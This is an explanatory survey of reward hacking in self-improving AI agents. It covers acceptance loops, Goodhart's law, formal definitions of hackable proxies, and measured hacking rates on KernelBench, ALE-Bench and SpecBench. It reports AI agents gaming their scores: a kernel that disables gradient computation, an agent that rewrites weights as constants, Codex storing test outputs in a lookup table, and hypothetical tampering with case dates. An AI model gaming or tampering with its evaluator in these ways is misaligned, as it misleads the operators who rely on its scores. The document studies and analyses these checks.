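# Reward hacking in self-improving agents and the checks proposed against it

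## The improvement loop, its score and the value the score stands for

A self-improving agent is an AI system that runs in a loop that repeatedly changes it. The loop may change its prompt (its standing instructions), code, tools, memory or the weights of its underlying language model. In each round, a program proposes a change, a test scores the result, and a rule determines whether the change is kept. Each later round starts from the changes kept so far. Researchers build such loops to reduce human engineering, and the software company Salesforce describes one for business agents.

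The score stands for what the institution running the agent wants from it. Reward hacking means raising the score in ways that do not produce more of what the institution wants, or that produce less of it. The problem is older than today's language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discussed it in 2016, when the familiar cases were programs that won video games by exploiting glitches. Self-improvement makes the problem more persistent, because the effect of a glitch ends with the game, while a self-improving agent keeps the trick and builds its next change on top of it.

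### One round of the loop

*Work Agents* (2026), which deals with AI systems for office work, gives the example of an agent that writes reports and keeps missing the deadline because it discovers too late that its source figures disagree. Checking the sources earlier may help more than the obvious fix, a stronger writing model, and the improvement loop is a way to find out whether it does.

A proposer starts the round. This is the model or program that suggests changes, and it may be the agent itself. Working from the records of late reports, it writes a version of the agent that checks its sources first. The new version is the candidate; the version currently in use is the incumbent. Then comes the evaluator, which is whatever produces the score: a set of tests, a second model acting as judge, a simulator, or measured results from real work. It runs the candidate on a batch of reports and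 returns a number, and an acceptance rule compares that number with the incumbent's. Write S for the score and δ for a margin that the operator fixes in advance, and the plainest rule is

replace the incumbent a with the candidate c if S(c) > S(a) + δ.

With δ set to zero, any measured gain is enough for a candidate to pass. A candidate that passes becomes the incumbent, and the next round starts from it. If a candidate fails, the incumbent stays and the proposer tries a different one.

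*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides the round into four stages: diagnosis, proposal, evaluation and implementation. Diagnosis deserves its own stage because a wrong explanation of why the reports are late leads to changes that don't address the cause, however carefully they are tested.

Acceptance rules vary more than the formula shows. Salesforce's default is greedy search, which takes the first improvement it finds. Other loops keep a pool of agents instead of a single current best. In the system from *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), every modified agent goes into an archive once the evaluator has scored it. The loop then picks parents for the next generation at random. An agent's odds of being picked rise with its performance and fall with the number of working offspring it already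 has.

The score can only guide the search by the differences it registers. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), an account of new research from the University of Cambridge, argues that in a loop with a fixed evaluator, improvement slows or stalls once the agent has learned everything the fixed signal can distinguish. The score may also keep rising after the useful changes have run out, which is worse than a stall.

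### What the loop can change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the possible changes into those to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and those to the scaffold (the paper's term for the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model). Scaffold changes are typically faster to make and easier to undo. Weight changes are slower but consolidate what the agent has learned across many kinds of task.

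Three systems illustrate the range of self-improving agents. The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) edits its own full Python codebase. Pu and colleagues report that it went from solving 17% of 50 software-repair tasks to a peak of 53% over 15 self-edits. *Hyperagents* puts the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program, so the agent can also rewrite how it improves itself. MASS, a 2026 system that Pu and colleagues describe, alternates between searching for better workflows and retraining the model's weights. It then uses the retrained model to do the tasks, propose the next changes and evaluate them.

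How deep a change goes matters as much as where it is made. Pu and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The shallowest change adds an instruction to the agent's prompt to run the tests before submitting. A deeper change leaves the prompt alone and alters the rule that selects the agent's training examples, so that they include more corrected cases of missed tests. A still deeper change alters the procedure for revising such rules. They call a system "recursive" only if it makes this last kind of change and reuses the result. Many self-improving agents are not recursive in this sense, and none of the checks discussed below depends on whether an agent is.

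The task objective and the acceptance criteria stay fixed through all three versions of that example. Zhang and colleagues likewise kept the evaluation protocol fixed, and in their main experiments they also prevented the agent from changing how parents were chosen.

### What the score stands for

The proxy score is the number the loop uses to compare changes. It only partly measures the intended value, which is what the institution wants from the agent. In a University of Bonn (2023) interview, a researcher on the subject explains that people use a proxy because they cannot perfectly assess the underlying goal. He gives the example of test scores, which are supposed to measure knowledge, but students or teachers can raise them without anyone learning more.

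In an invented example of the gap, a benefits office handles 10,000 cases a month with the help of a self-improving agent. The proxy score is the share of cases closed within 7 days. The intended value is the share closed within 7 days whose decision still stands after 90 days. One month, the loop accepts a change that makes the agent decide sooner, with less evidence.

| | Before the change | After the change |
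|---|---|---|
| Cases in the month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Closed within 7 days | 6,000 | 7,500 |
| Closed within 7 days and still standing after 90 days | 5,400 (90% of those closed) | 5,100 (68% of those closed) |
| Proxy score | 60% | 75% |
| Intended value | 54% | 51% |

The score rises by 15 points and the value falls by 3. Each month, 300 fewer people get a quick decision that lasts, and the number who get a quick decision that does not last rises from 600 to 2,400.

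The office might still reasonably use the score, because the intended value is the score multiplied by the share of quick decisions that stand. With 75% of cases closed, the value stays at 54% if 72% of those decisions stand (0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54). If 80% had stood, the value would have risen to 60%, along with the score. A proxy can therefore work well until a change affects something it doesn't measure.

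Much of the 7-day figure's appeal is that it is quicker and cheaper to measure than the intended value, and harder to dispute. The office knows within a week whether it closed a case, but it needs another 90 days to know whether the decision stood, and a loop that runs one round a week would complete about a dozen more rounds in that time. An experienced caseworker could reread each file to check the decision, but that would cost too much to make automation worthwhile. The intended value is also open to dispute, since claimants may care most about wrongful refusals and the finance ministry about wrongful payments. And a wrongful refusal counts as a decision that stood if the claimant never appeals.

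Institutions had this problem long before they had agents. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* retells the story of a city that wanted fewer rats and measured its progress by counting rat tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails. Then tailless rats appeared in the streets, perhaps left alive to breed, and some people started farming rats. This pattern is usually called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

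*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that every accepted update in a self-improving agent's run can raise the measured score while the true score falls, even with no adversary involved. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues report that coding agents improve easily computed measures without improving the real objective.

### Four faults that look alike

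A score that rises without the value is a symptom with several possible causes, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

The most innocent cause is chance error. Suppose the benefits office scores each version of its agent on its own random sample of 200 cases, and the true closing rate is 60%. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so an exact copy of the agent would beat the original by 5 points or more about 15% of the time. With 10,000 cases per version, the standard error falls to 0.7 points, so chance can't explain the 15-point rise or the 3-point fall in the example. Real loops often use far fewer cases. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an account of a self-improving research agent, a single-run comparison gave a candidate 0.944 against the incumbent's 0.927, at about twice the cost. The paper calls the gain "within noise",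 and the loop rejected the candidate. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (2026) reports two runs that had nominally identical settings and the same test cases but gave materially different results. The same extra training seemed to help the agent recognise cases that should go to a person in one run and to hurt in the other. The remedy is to repeat the comparison, since a lucky gain tends to vanish on a rerun.

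Rerunning the same test does not reveal overfitting, because the gain is real on the tasks in the test set and absent elsewhere. For example, the benefits agent might pick up a rule that happens to settle those 200 files and no others. Testing on fresh tasks of the same kind does reveal it. *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (2026) made that comparison over six runs. Accepted changes gained 0.0064 on the tasks used to select them, while the final agents lost 0.0486 on a fresh set of 60 tasks. The paper argues that noise cannot produce opposite signs at these magnitudes. That seems too confident for averages over 20 episodes, and the gain is close to zero, so the result is better read as an illustration of overfitting than as a measurement of its size.

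Fresh tasks don't help when the score measures the wrong thing. The benefits office could double its sample and draw new cases every week, and the closing rate would still be 75%, because the agent really is closing those cases. The best-known real example doesn't involve a self-improving agent. As *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) recounts, Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a widely used health-risk algorithm used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need and so gave sicker Black patients too low a priority. The mismatch went largely unnoticed until outside researchers audited the choice of proxy. *Infinity Machine* describes another example, in a task scored by the number of parameters in a program. With the score stuck at six, an agent "reached one parameter" in two and a half minutes by rewriting four weights as constants in the code, where they no longer counted.

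In evaluator tampering, the agent gets its score by altering or reading the scoring process instead of doing the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a hypothetical board-game program that interferes with the sensor counting its points. In the benefits office, an agent with write access to the case system could change the dates on which claims arrived, so that old cases count as closed within a week. Unlike hasty decisions, these changes don't close any cases. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), who built a benchmark for such behaviour in machine-learning work, use "tampering" for changes to how the metric is computed or reported, and "leakage" for access to held-out data or labels during training. Evaluator tampering in the broader sense includes both.

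The evaluator should be kept where the agent cannot alter it, because testing on more cases or fresh ones will not reliably reveal that it has been corrupted. *L3M* (2026), which presents a runtime for self-improving agents, requires that someone other than the optimiser hold the specification and the evaluation criteria. *Regimes* (2026) keeps its diagnostic categories fixed so that the optimiser cannot change how its own success is measured.

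All four faults can lead to false acceptance, which means keeping a change that brings no real improvement. Chance error alone is not reward hacking, because a lucky draw does not raise the score the agent would get next time. Overfitting, a wrong measure and tampering all fit the definition, and none requires the agent to intend anything.

### Five checks

Five checks on the loop bear on these faults:

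- Held-out tasks are tasks that neither the agent nor the proposer can see or train on, such as a batch of old claims that the office keeps locked away for judging candidates.
- A negative control is a change, agent or task for which no real gain is possible, for instance an exact copy of the incumbent entered as a candidate, so that any measured gain reveals a fault in the measurement.
- Delayed outcomes are results that the office can observe only some time after the agent has acted, such as whether a decision still stands after 90 days.
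- A hard gate is a condition that a candidate must meet whatever its score, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) wants such conditions to be mechanical checks that no judge model can override.
- Escalation passes the decision about a change from the automated loop to a person.

These five are grouped for convenience, not according to a published standard, and some systems combine several of them. *Infinity Machine* used a set of tasks hidden from its agents, tested its verifier on both known good results and planted bad ones, and added an independent reviewer. It also left a human to decide whether a gain of 0.017 was worth twice the cost. *HarnessX* (2026), a system for evolving the code around a model, rejects any edit that breaks a previously solved task. It can also require human approval for edits above a set level of risk, but its automated experiments never used this step.

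## How selecting on a score separates it from the intended value

A loop that keeps the highest-scoring candidate tends to keep one whose score overstates its value. This happens even if every candidate is tested the same way and nothing is gaming the test, because a high score partly reflects value and partly reflects luck or some quirk in the test. The amount of harm depends on the errors in the score, so it helps to start with errors that are as well behaved as possible.

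### The best of eight candidates

A candidate's score is S = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error, both measured relative to the incumbent's level, which is set to 0. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The proposer submits eight candidates, and the loop takes the one with the highest S.

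The variances of independent quantities add, so S has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414. The largest of eight draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.424. The winner's expected score is therefore 1.424 × 1.414, or about 2.01.

The true value V and the error X have the same distribution, and the loop selects only on their sum, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's score. The winner's expected true value is about 1.01, and the rest of its expected score is error.

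Selection still helped, since a candidate picked at random would have had an expected value of 0. But the score was twice the actual gain, and an error-free test would have found a candidate with a value of 1.42. With 100 candidates, the winner's expected score is 3.55 and its expected value is 1.77, so both the value and the overstatement grow with the number of candidates. A noisier test increases the ratio of score to value. On average, value makes up σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²) of the winner's score, where σ_V and σ_X are the standard deviations of value and error. If σ_X is twice σ_V, that share is one fifth.

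On a rerun, the winner will score about 1.01 on average if X was chance error, but 2.01 again if X comes from a lasting quirk of the test, such as giving longer answers higher scores. Lasting quirks also accumulate, so ten such rounds, each starting from the previous round's winner and finding a new quirk, would raise the score by about 20 and the value by about 10.

All of this assumes that the average proposed change does no harm. Once an agent works fairly well, most changes probably make it worse. Suppose the average candidate has a true value of −1.5, with everything else as before. The winner of eight now has an expected score of 0.51 but an expected value of −0.49, so on average it appears to be a small improvement but makes the agent slightly worse. A winner with score s has an expected value of (s − 1.5)/2, so any winner that beats the incumbent by less than 1.5 makes the agent worse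 on average. A margin δ of 1.5 in the acceptance rule would reject those winners, but the operator would have to know how bad the typical proposal is to set it.

### Errors with heavy tails

A high score can be poor evidence of high value when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose values follow a standard normal distribution and an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ (for x of 1 or more). An ordinary candidate could score 10 or so with an error of more than 10, which has a chance of 1 in 1,000. A candidate could also reach 10 with a value of at least 5 and an error of at least 5, but the chance of that is about 2 in a billion. Almost every candidate that scores 10 is therefore an ordinary one with an extreme error. If errors were normal, large ones would be so rare that an even split between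 value and error would be far more likely, and a score of 10 would be good evidence of an excellent candidate.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version for independent value V and error X. If the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the value's, the average value of candidates scoring above a threshold falls back to the population average as the threshold rises, so choosing the very highest scores is no better than choosing at random. If the error's tail is light and value has no upper limit, that average grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same sum of goal and error. It finds that score and goal correlate negatively among the top scorers when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

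A score with a maximum, such as the percentage of tests passed, can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. But in a self-improving agent, a bug in the test has a similar effect if it gives full marks to any program that exploits it. Such programs may be very rare among the candidates, but a search for high scores will select them over real improvements that score lower.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict human ratings and then train a language model to score well on it. Kwa and colleagues also checked two small open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. That would be reassuring if error and value were independent, which Kwa and colleagues doubt. They give an example in which V is standard normal and the errors have a standard deviation of 2 for candidates with V between −1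 and 1 and are zero for everyone else. The errors have light tails and average 0 at every level of value. Yet the top scores go to candidates in the middle group, because only their scores can be inflated by error. Kwa and colleagues give the average value of these top scorers as 0 in the limit. It should be 1, since candidates near the upper edge of the middle group need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but in either case selecting for ever higher scores does not keep raising the average value.

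### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which both *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise. The gap in the best-of-eight example above is the regressional variant, in which the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so selecting on the proxy also selects for the difference between them. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. It treats this variant as the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far to discount the score (by half, in the best-of-eight example). The discount corrects the operator's expectations, but it doesn't change which candidate wins if all the scores are equally noisy.

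In the extremal variant, optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. In the benefits office from the previous section, caseworkers who close a case in five days may decide as soundly as those who take seven, and perhaps more soundly because they are better organised. That comparison can't be used to judge an agent that closes a case in four seconds. This variant is harder to predict because nothing in the data from the familiar range indicates the problem.

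Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy and the goal share a cause but the proxy does not itself produce the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Selecting on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

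The adversarial variant requires a person or system that manipulates the proxy for its own ends. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings. An agent that edits the arrival dates of its cases is another example.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

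An imperfect proxy would be safe to optimise if it never ranked two agents the wrong way round. Skalse and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected proxy score of a policy π (a rule for how to act) and J₂(π) its expected true value. The proxy is hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is unhackable if it never scores the worse of two policies higher. It may still give equal scores to policies that differ in intended value, or different scores to policies of equal value.

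Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with each clean room worth 1 to its owner. Checking all eight combinations of rooms confirms that a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic (true value 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (true value 2). Leaving out fine detail can be just as risky. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, a proxy that counts clean rooms ranks the attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth more than the other two combined.

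The paper proves that almost no proxy is unhackable once the set contains every policy, including those that act at random. The only exceptions rank all policies exactly as the true value does or give every policy the same score. The two-room proxy for the cleaning robot, which ignores the kitchen, was safe over eight fixed plans but fails when the robot can randomise. It gives a policy of always cleaning only the attic a score of 1, and a policy of always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom nine times in ten a score of 0.9, while their true values are 1 and 1.9. Randomising lets the robot trade a little of what the proxy counts for a lot of what it ignores.

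This rules out a guarantee that covers every agent an improvement loop could ever reach, but not a sound proxy for a limited set of agents. Skalse and colleagues also prove that every finite set of policies has at least one non-trivial unhackable pair of proxy and goal, though an institution's existing proxy may not belong to such a pair. Hackability means only that some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the goal. It doesn't establish whether the search will find that change or how far the goal would fall. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative and leave open the case of limited optimisation.

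*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a later, less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Suppose the benefits office starts at a true value of 54%, reaches 60% and falls back to 57% as the score peaks. Its proxy is hackable under the definition by Skalse and colleagues, because the last step raised the score but lowered the true value. It is not hackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the final 57% is still above the starting 54%.

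### Measured and unmeasured work

Economists reached a related result before machine learning researchers did. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for results on the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. An employer who cares about both kinds of task may therefore do better with weak incentives, or even a flat wage, than with large rewards for the measured ones.

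Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI agents. Their agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N aspects of quality, each with diminishing returns, and the evaluator covers only K of them. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent's behaviour depends on the evaluator's weights rather than the institution's own priorities, which the agent may have partly absorbed in training. The agent gives each aspect a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is the evaluator's weight and w is the institution's. This falls to (1 − λ)w for aspects the evaluator doesn't cover.

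Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between speed and soundness. The two matter equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, but the evaluator scores only speed.

| λ | Effort on speed | Effort on soundness | Speed | Soundness | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.15 | 0.31 | 3.46 |

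Measured quality rises as total value falls. Wang and Huang's Proposition 1 shows more generally that whenever the evaluator misses some aspects and λ is above 0, the agent puts no more effort into those aspects than the ideal division would, and usually less. Total value then falls short of the ideal.

The result measures the loss against the best use of the same effort, so it is milder than the paper's description of reward hacking as a "structural equilibrium" suggests. It doesn't imply that value declines as an agent improves. If self-improvement doubled the budget to 20 units at λ = 0.5, the total value would rise from 4.24 to 6.00, against an ideal of 6.32. The unmeasured work would also improve in this example, though less than it could have.

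In Proposition 2, Wang and Huang assume that each tool an agent has adds an aspect of quality, and that a fixed share of the pairs of tools adds another, because one tool's output can be the wrong input for the next. The number of aspects then grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of aspects it covers tends to zero. Suppose every pair adds an aspect and the office can check five aspects per tool. With 10 tools it covers 50 of 55 aspects, and with 40 tools it covers 200 of 820. This count doesn't weight aspects by importance, so the 620 unchecked ones might matter little.

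Some of the paper's other claims need repair. Its proof that distortion keeps growing with the number of tools relies on distortion rising steadily as coverage falls, which Proposition 1 does not establish. A corollary states that an agent over-invests in any measured aspect that the evaluator weights more heavily than the institution does. This fails if the evaluator overweights another aspect even more, because effort is limited and goes to the most overweighted aspect first. The paper also claims that better coverage and better training reinforce each other, but it gives only an intuition for this, not a proof.

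Wang and Huang offer two other conjectures. The first is that above some capability threshold, an agent starts to spend effort on making itself harder to evaluate, for instance by producing output too complex for the evaluator to judge. The second is that around this threshold, a more capable agent may leave the institution worse off. Both assume that evaluation covers less as agents grow more capable, and even with that assumption, the argument for the threshold is incomplete. The propositions assume an agent that takes its evaluator as given, so they don't support the conjectures.

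### Many rounds of accepted updates

The problems described so far come from errors in the score or from effort shifting toward what the score covers. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that every accepted update can lower the true score even when the acceptance rule compares scores without error.

Moser and colleagues first consider the best an automated gate could do. With no limit on running time, no gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else. For any gate, one can write a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. A time limit prevents this, because a candidate that has to run the whole gate inside itself will exceed the limit. A gate that tests a finite list of candidates under a time limit can therefore be perfectly reliable about the time-limited score, but even this gate goes wrong over many rounds.

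The construction uses 2k tasks, each with a time limit. The original agent solves all of them, but none within the limit, so its score is 0 and its true score is 2k. Each update makes the agent answer one more task immediately and give up on another that it used to solve slowly. With k = 3, there are six tasks, and the run goes as follows.

| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Time-limited score | True score |
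|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In general, the measured score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. The gate correctly identifies each new version as higher-scoring, but it doesn't count the answers lost with each gain, because those answers came after the time limit.

Moser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the limit short in ordinary rounds, so that the loop runs quickly, and occasionally retesting with a longer one. A retest that allowed enough time for the slow answers would show that the final agent solves three tasks and the original solved six. The retest has to include the original agent or another early version, because the final agent solves three tasks under either limit, so testing it alone would not reveal the decline.

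The proof shows that such a run is possible, but not how often a real proposer would make these trades. It also starts from an extreme case, an agent that can do everything but scores zero. Still, giving up hard cases to answer easy ones faster is an ordinary way to save time. The rule also covers only losses that a longer limit reveals. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the drift could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of retests. A proposer that learns from repeated results on one test set raises a separate statistical problem, discussed below with the reuse of held-out tasks.

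### Overoptimisation and the case for stopping early

If too much optimisation does the damage, optimising less might prevent it. The classic evidence for this comes from experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement so that they could measure the true value at will. They then optimised language models against imperfect proxies for the gold model and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

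They described how the gold score changes under reinforcement learning with a formula,

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output has moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and on how much data trained it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), while the whole gain is gone at d = e^(α/β). The best stopping point thus lies about 37% of the way, measured in d, to the point where optimisation has achieved nothing.

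These curves are now mainly of historical interest, because the judge was a model and the language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that the pattern might break down once models could do so. Later work has found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula fitted well, but a plain quadratic in d did about as well, so the rise and fall looks better established than its exact shape. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) lists combining several reward models and scoring pessimistically where the reward model is unsure as two remedies that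 can soften the decline. The decline can also be sudden. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

Kwa and colleagues found the decline puzzling because the reward models they examined looked light-tailed, and light-tailed errors that are independent of value shouldn't cause one. They suspect that the errors do depend on value, so that whatever earns an answer an undeserved high score also tends to make it worse.

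*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for limiting optimisation. It compares an agent that optimises a proxy with a baseline, the best result available to a policy chosen without any knowledge of the goal or the environment. If the agent is capable enough to find the proxy's true maximum, the designer would have to convey an enormous amount of information about the goal to keep it from doing catastrophically worse than the baseline. However few bits the designer can convey, though, there is some proxy and some lower level of optimisation pressure at which the agent beats the baseline. Marklund et al. call this Goldilocks' Law.

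The pessimistic result assumes that when an agent learns how good one outcome is, it can infer nothing about other outcomes, except at most a cluster of similar ones. Real goals have far more structure than that. The optimistic result only shows that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist. It doesn't show an operator how to determine whether a given proxy is suitable or how much pressure to apply.

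Marklund and colleagues note that developers limit optimisation in practice by keeping a model close to its original version or by stopping training early, and that both methods give up some of the value that more optimisation might have brought. Keeping the model close also doesn't guarantee that the score tracks the intended value if the score's errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can then reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original, by very rarely producing an output with an enormous error.

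Keeping a self-improving agent close to its starting point is harder because every accepted candidate becomes the new starting point. Even if the size of each change is limited, many small changes can add up to a large one, so the limit has to apply to the distance from a fixed early version. Early stopping is easier to apply, as a cap on the number of rounds. But the proxy score keeps rising after the true value peaks, so choosing the cap requires some measurement of the true value along the way.

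## What has been measured in self-improving agents

To measure reward hacking, researchers need a second score that is closer to the intended value and hidden from the loop. The loop selects on the proxy score, and researchers then rate its results on the hidden one. Most published rates of reward hacking come from loops that improve a program but leave the agent that writes it unchanged. Selection works the same way when a loop improves the agent, but an unchanged agent can't carry a trick from one task to the next, so these experiments don't measure how tricks accumulate in a self-improving agent.

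### Faster kernels that do not speed up training

The most direct measurement is in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*. Its full text also appears as an appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which is by the same four researchers but has its own tasks and results.

In the earlier study, a language model had 100 steps to improve a program. At each step it proposed edits and ran a public test, and a tree search picked the versions to develop further. The researchers tried three leading models of late 2025 (Gemini-3-Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude-Opus-4.5) in five configurations of the loop, one plain and four with some form of self-critique. They ran every combination three times, for a total of about 2,400 runs.

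Forty-three of the tasks came from KernelBench, a collection of GPU kernels, which are small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The public score was the kernel's speed on its own, relative to a reference version. The hidden score was the training speed of a whole model with the new kernel in place. A run counted as a hack if

public speedup > 1.0 and hidden speedup ≤ 1.0,

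or if the kernel was faster on its own but failed the hidden test altogether. For instance, a kernel that switches off the calculation of gradients may be quick by itself, but it is useless for training.

Another ten tasks came from ALE-Bench, a set of hard optimisation problems such as scheduling and packing. For these tasks, the public score covered a limited set of test instances and the hidden score covered the full set. A hack therefore meant overfitting, where the score rose on the public instances but not on the full set.

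By this count, 73.8% of KernelBench runs and 46.8% of ALE-Bench runs were hacks. Those figures appear to pool all five configurations. The plain loop had rates of 78.5% on KernelBench and 44.1% on ALE-Bench.

The count records an outcome and doesn't show how the agent reached it. Some kernels exploited the test, but a real improvement can also fail to show up in training. If an operation takes 2% of a model's training time, making it run 1.2 times as fast speeds up training by only 0.3%. The rule leaves no margin for timing noise, so if timings of the training run have a standard deviation of 0.5%, about one such kernel in four will show no gain and count as a hack.

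The study also reports that reward hacking increased as the search got longer, from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Its abstract calls these figures the percentage of reward hacking, but the main text describes them as the gap between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a hidden gain. That gap would equal the hacking rate if every kernel that sped up training was also faster on its own. A gap of 57.8 points is consistent with the plain loop's hacking rate of 78.5% only if about a fifth of tasks had a kernel that sped up training without being faster on its own. That seems unlikely, so the two figures probably come from different sets of runs.

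Some widening is also unavoidable, because no program has gained on either score before the search starts. The researchers suggest that the early steps find most of the real gains and that later steps increasingly select exploits. The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit a search that keeps finding legitimate speedups too small to matter in training. Hacking does not increase over time in every loop. It fell during the AIDE² run, which is covered in the discussion of held-out tasks.

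### Asking the agent to check itself

The four other configurations tested a lightweight remedy, called retrospection in the study. From time to time, the loop showed the model the history of the search, including code changes and scores, and asked whether it was exploiting quirks of the benchmark. If the model answered yes, the loop added its criticism to the prompts for later steps. Retrospection did not change the scoring method or the selection rule.

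| When the model reviewed the search | Hacking rate, KernelBench | Hacking rate, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a step, with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a step, with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a step, with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two of the four versions reduced hacking on KernelBench, by 17 and 19 points. But there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should work when 10% and 20% do not, and the paper offers none. The version that did best on KernelBench raised the ALE-Bench rate by almost 21 points. The ALE-Bench rates are very uncertain because they come from only ten problems (Gemini-3-Pro's plain rate was 43.3%, plus or minus 19.3), so this increase may not be real either.

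ALE-Bench is also poorly suited to self-critique. A kernel that switches off gradients shows the problem in its code, but a packing program that overfits the public instances may look just like one that doesn't, because the history contains no results from the hidden instances.

### Programs that pass the visible tests

*SpecBench* uses much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. The agent sees a written specification and a set of tests, each of which checks one feature. The hidden tests combine those features in ways that the specification requires. For each program, Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

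Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Nearly every agent came close to full marks on the visible tests, regardless of its score on the hidden tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores under three different search strategies. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones. The worst gaps also grew with task size. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap.

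Selecting programs by score can discard the better one, as happened in a run where the task was to write a C compiler. An early version was a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The search kept this table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

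Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had written features that worked separately but not together. In one database, the code for joining tables and the code for grouping rows each passed its own tests, but a query that grouped rows by a column from a joined table failed. That program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate hacking, but its 65-point gap counts towards the same measure, which therefore combines exploits with ordinary bugs. The gap can also be zero for a program that doesn't work at all, because it fails both sets of tests.

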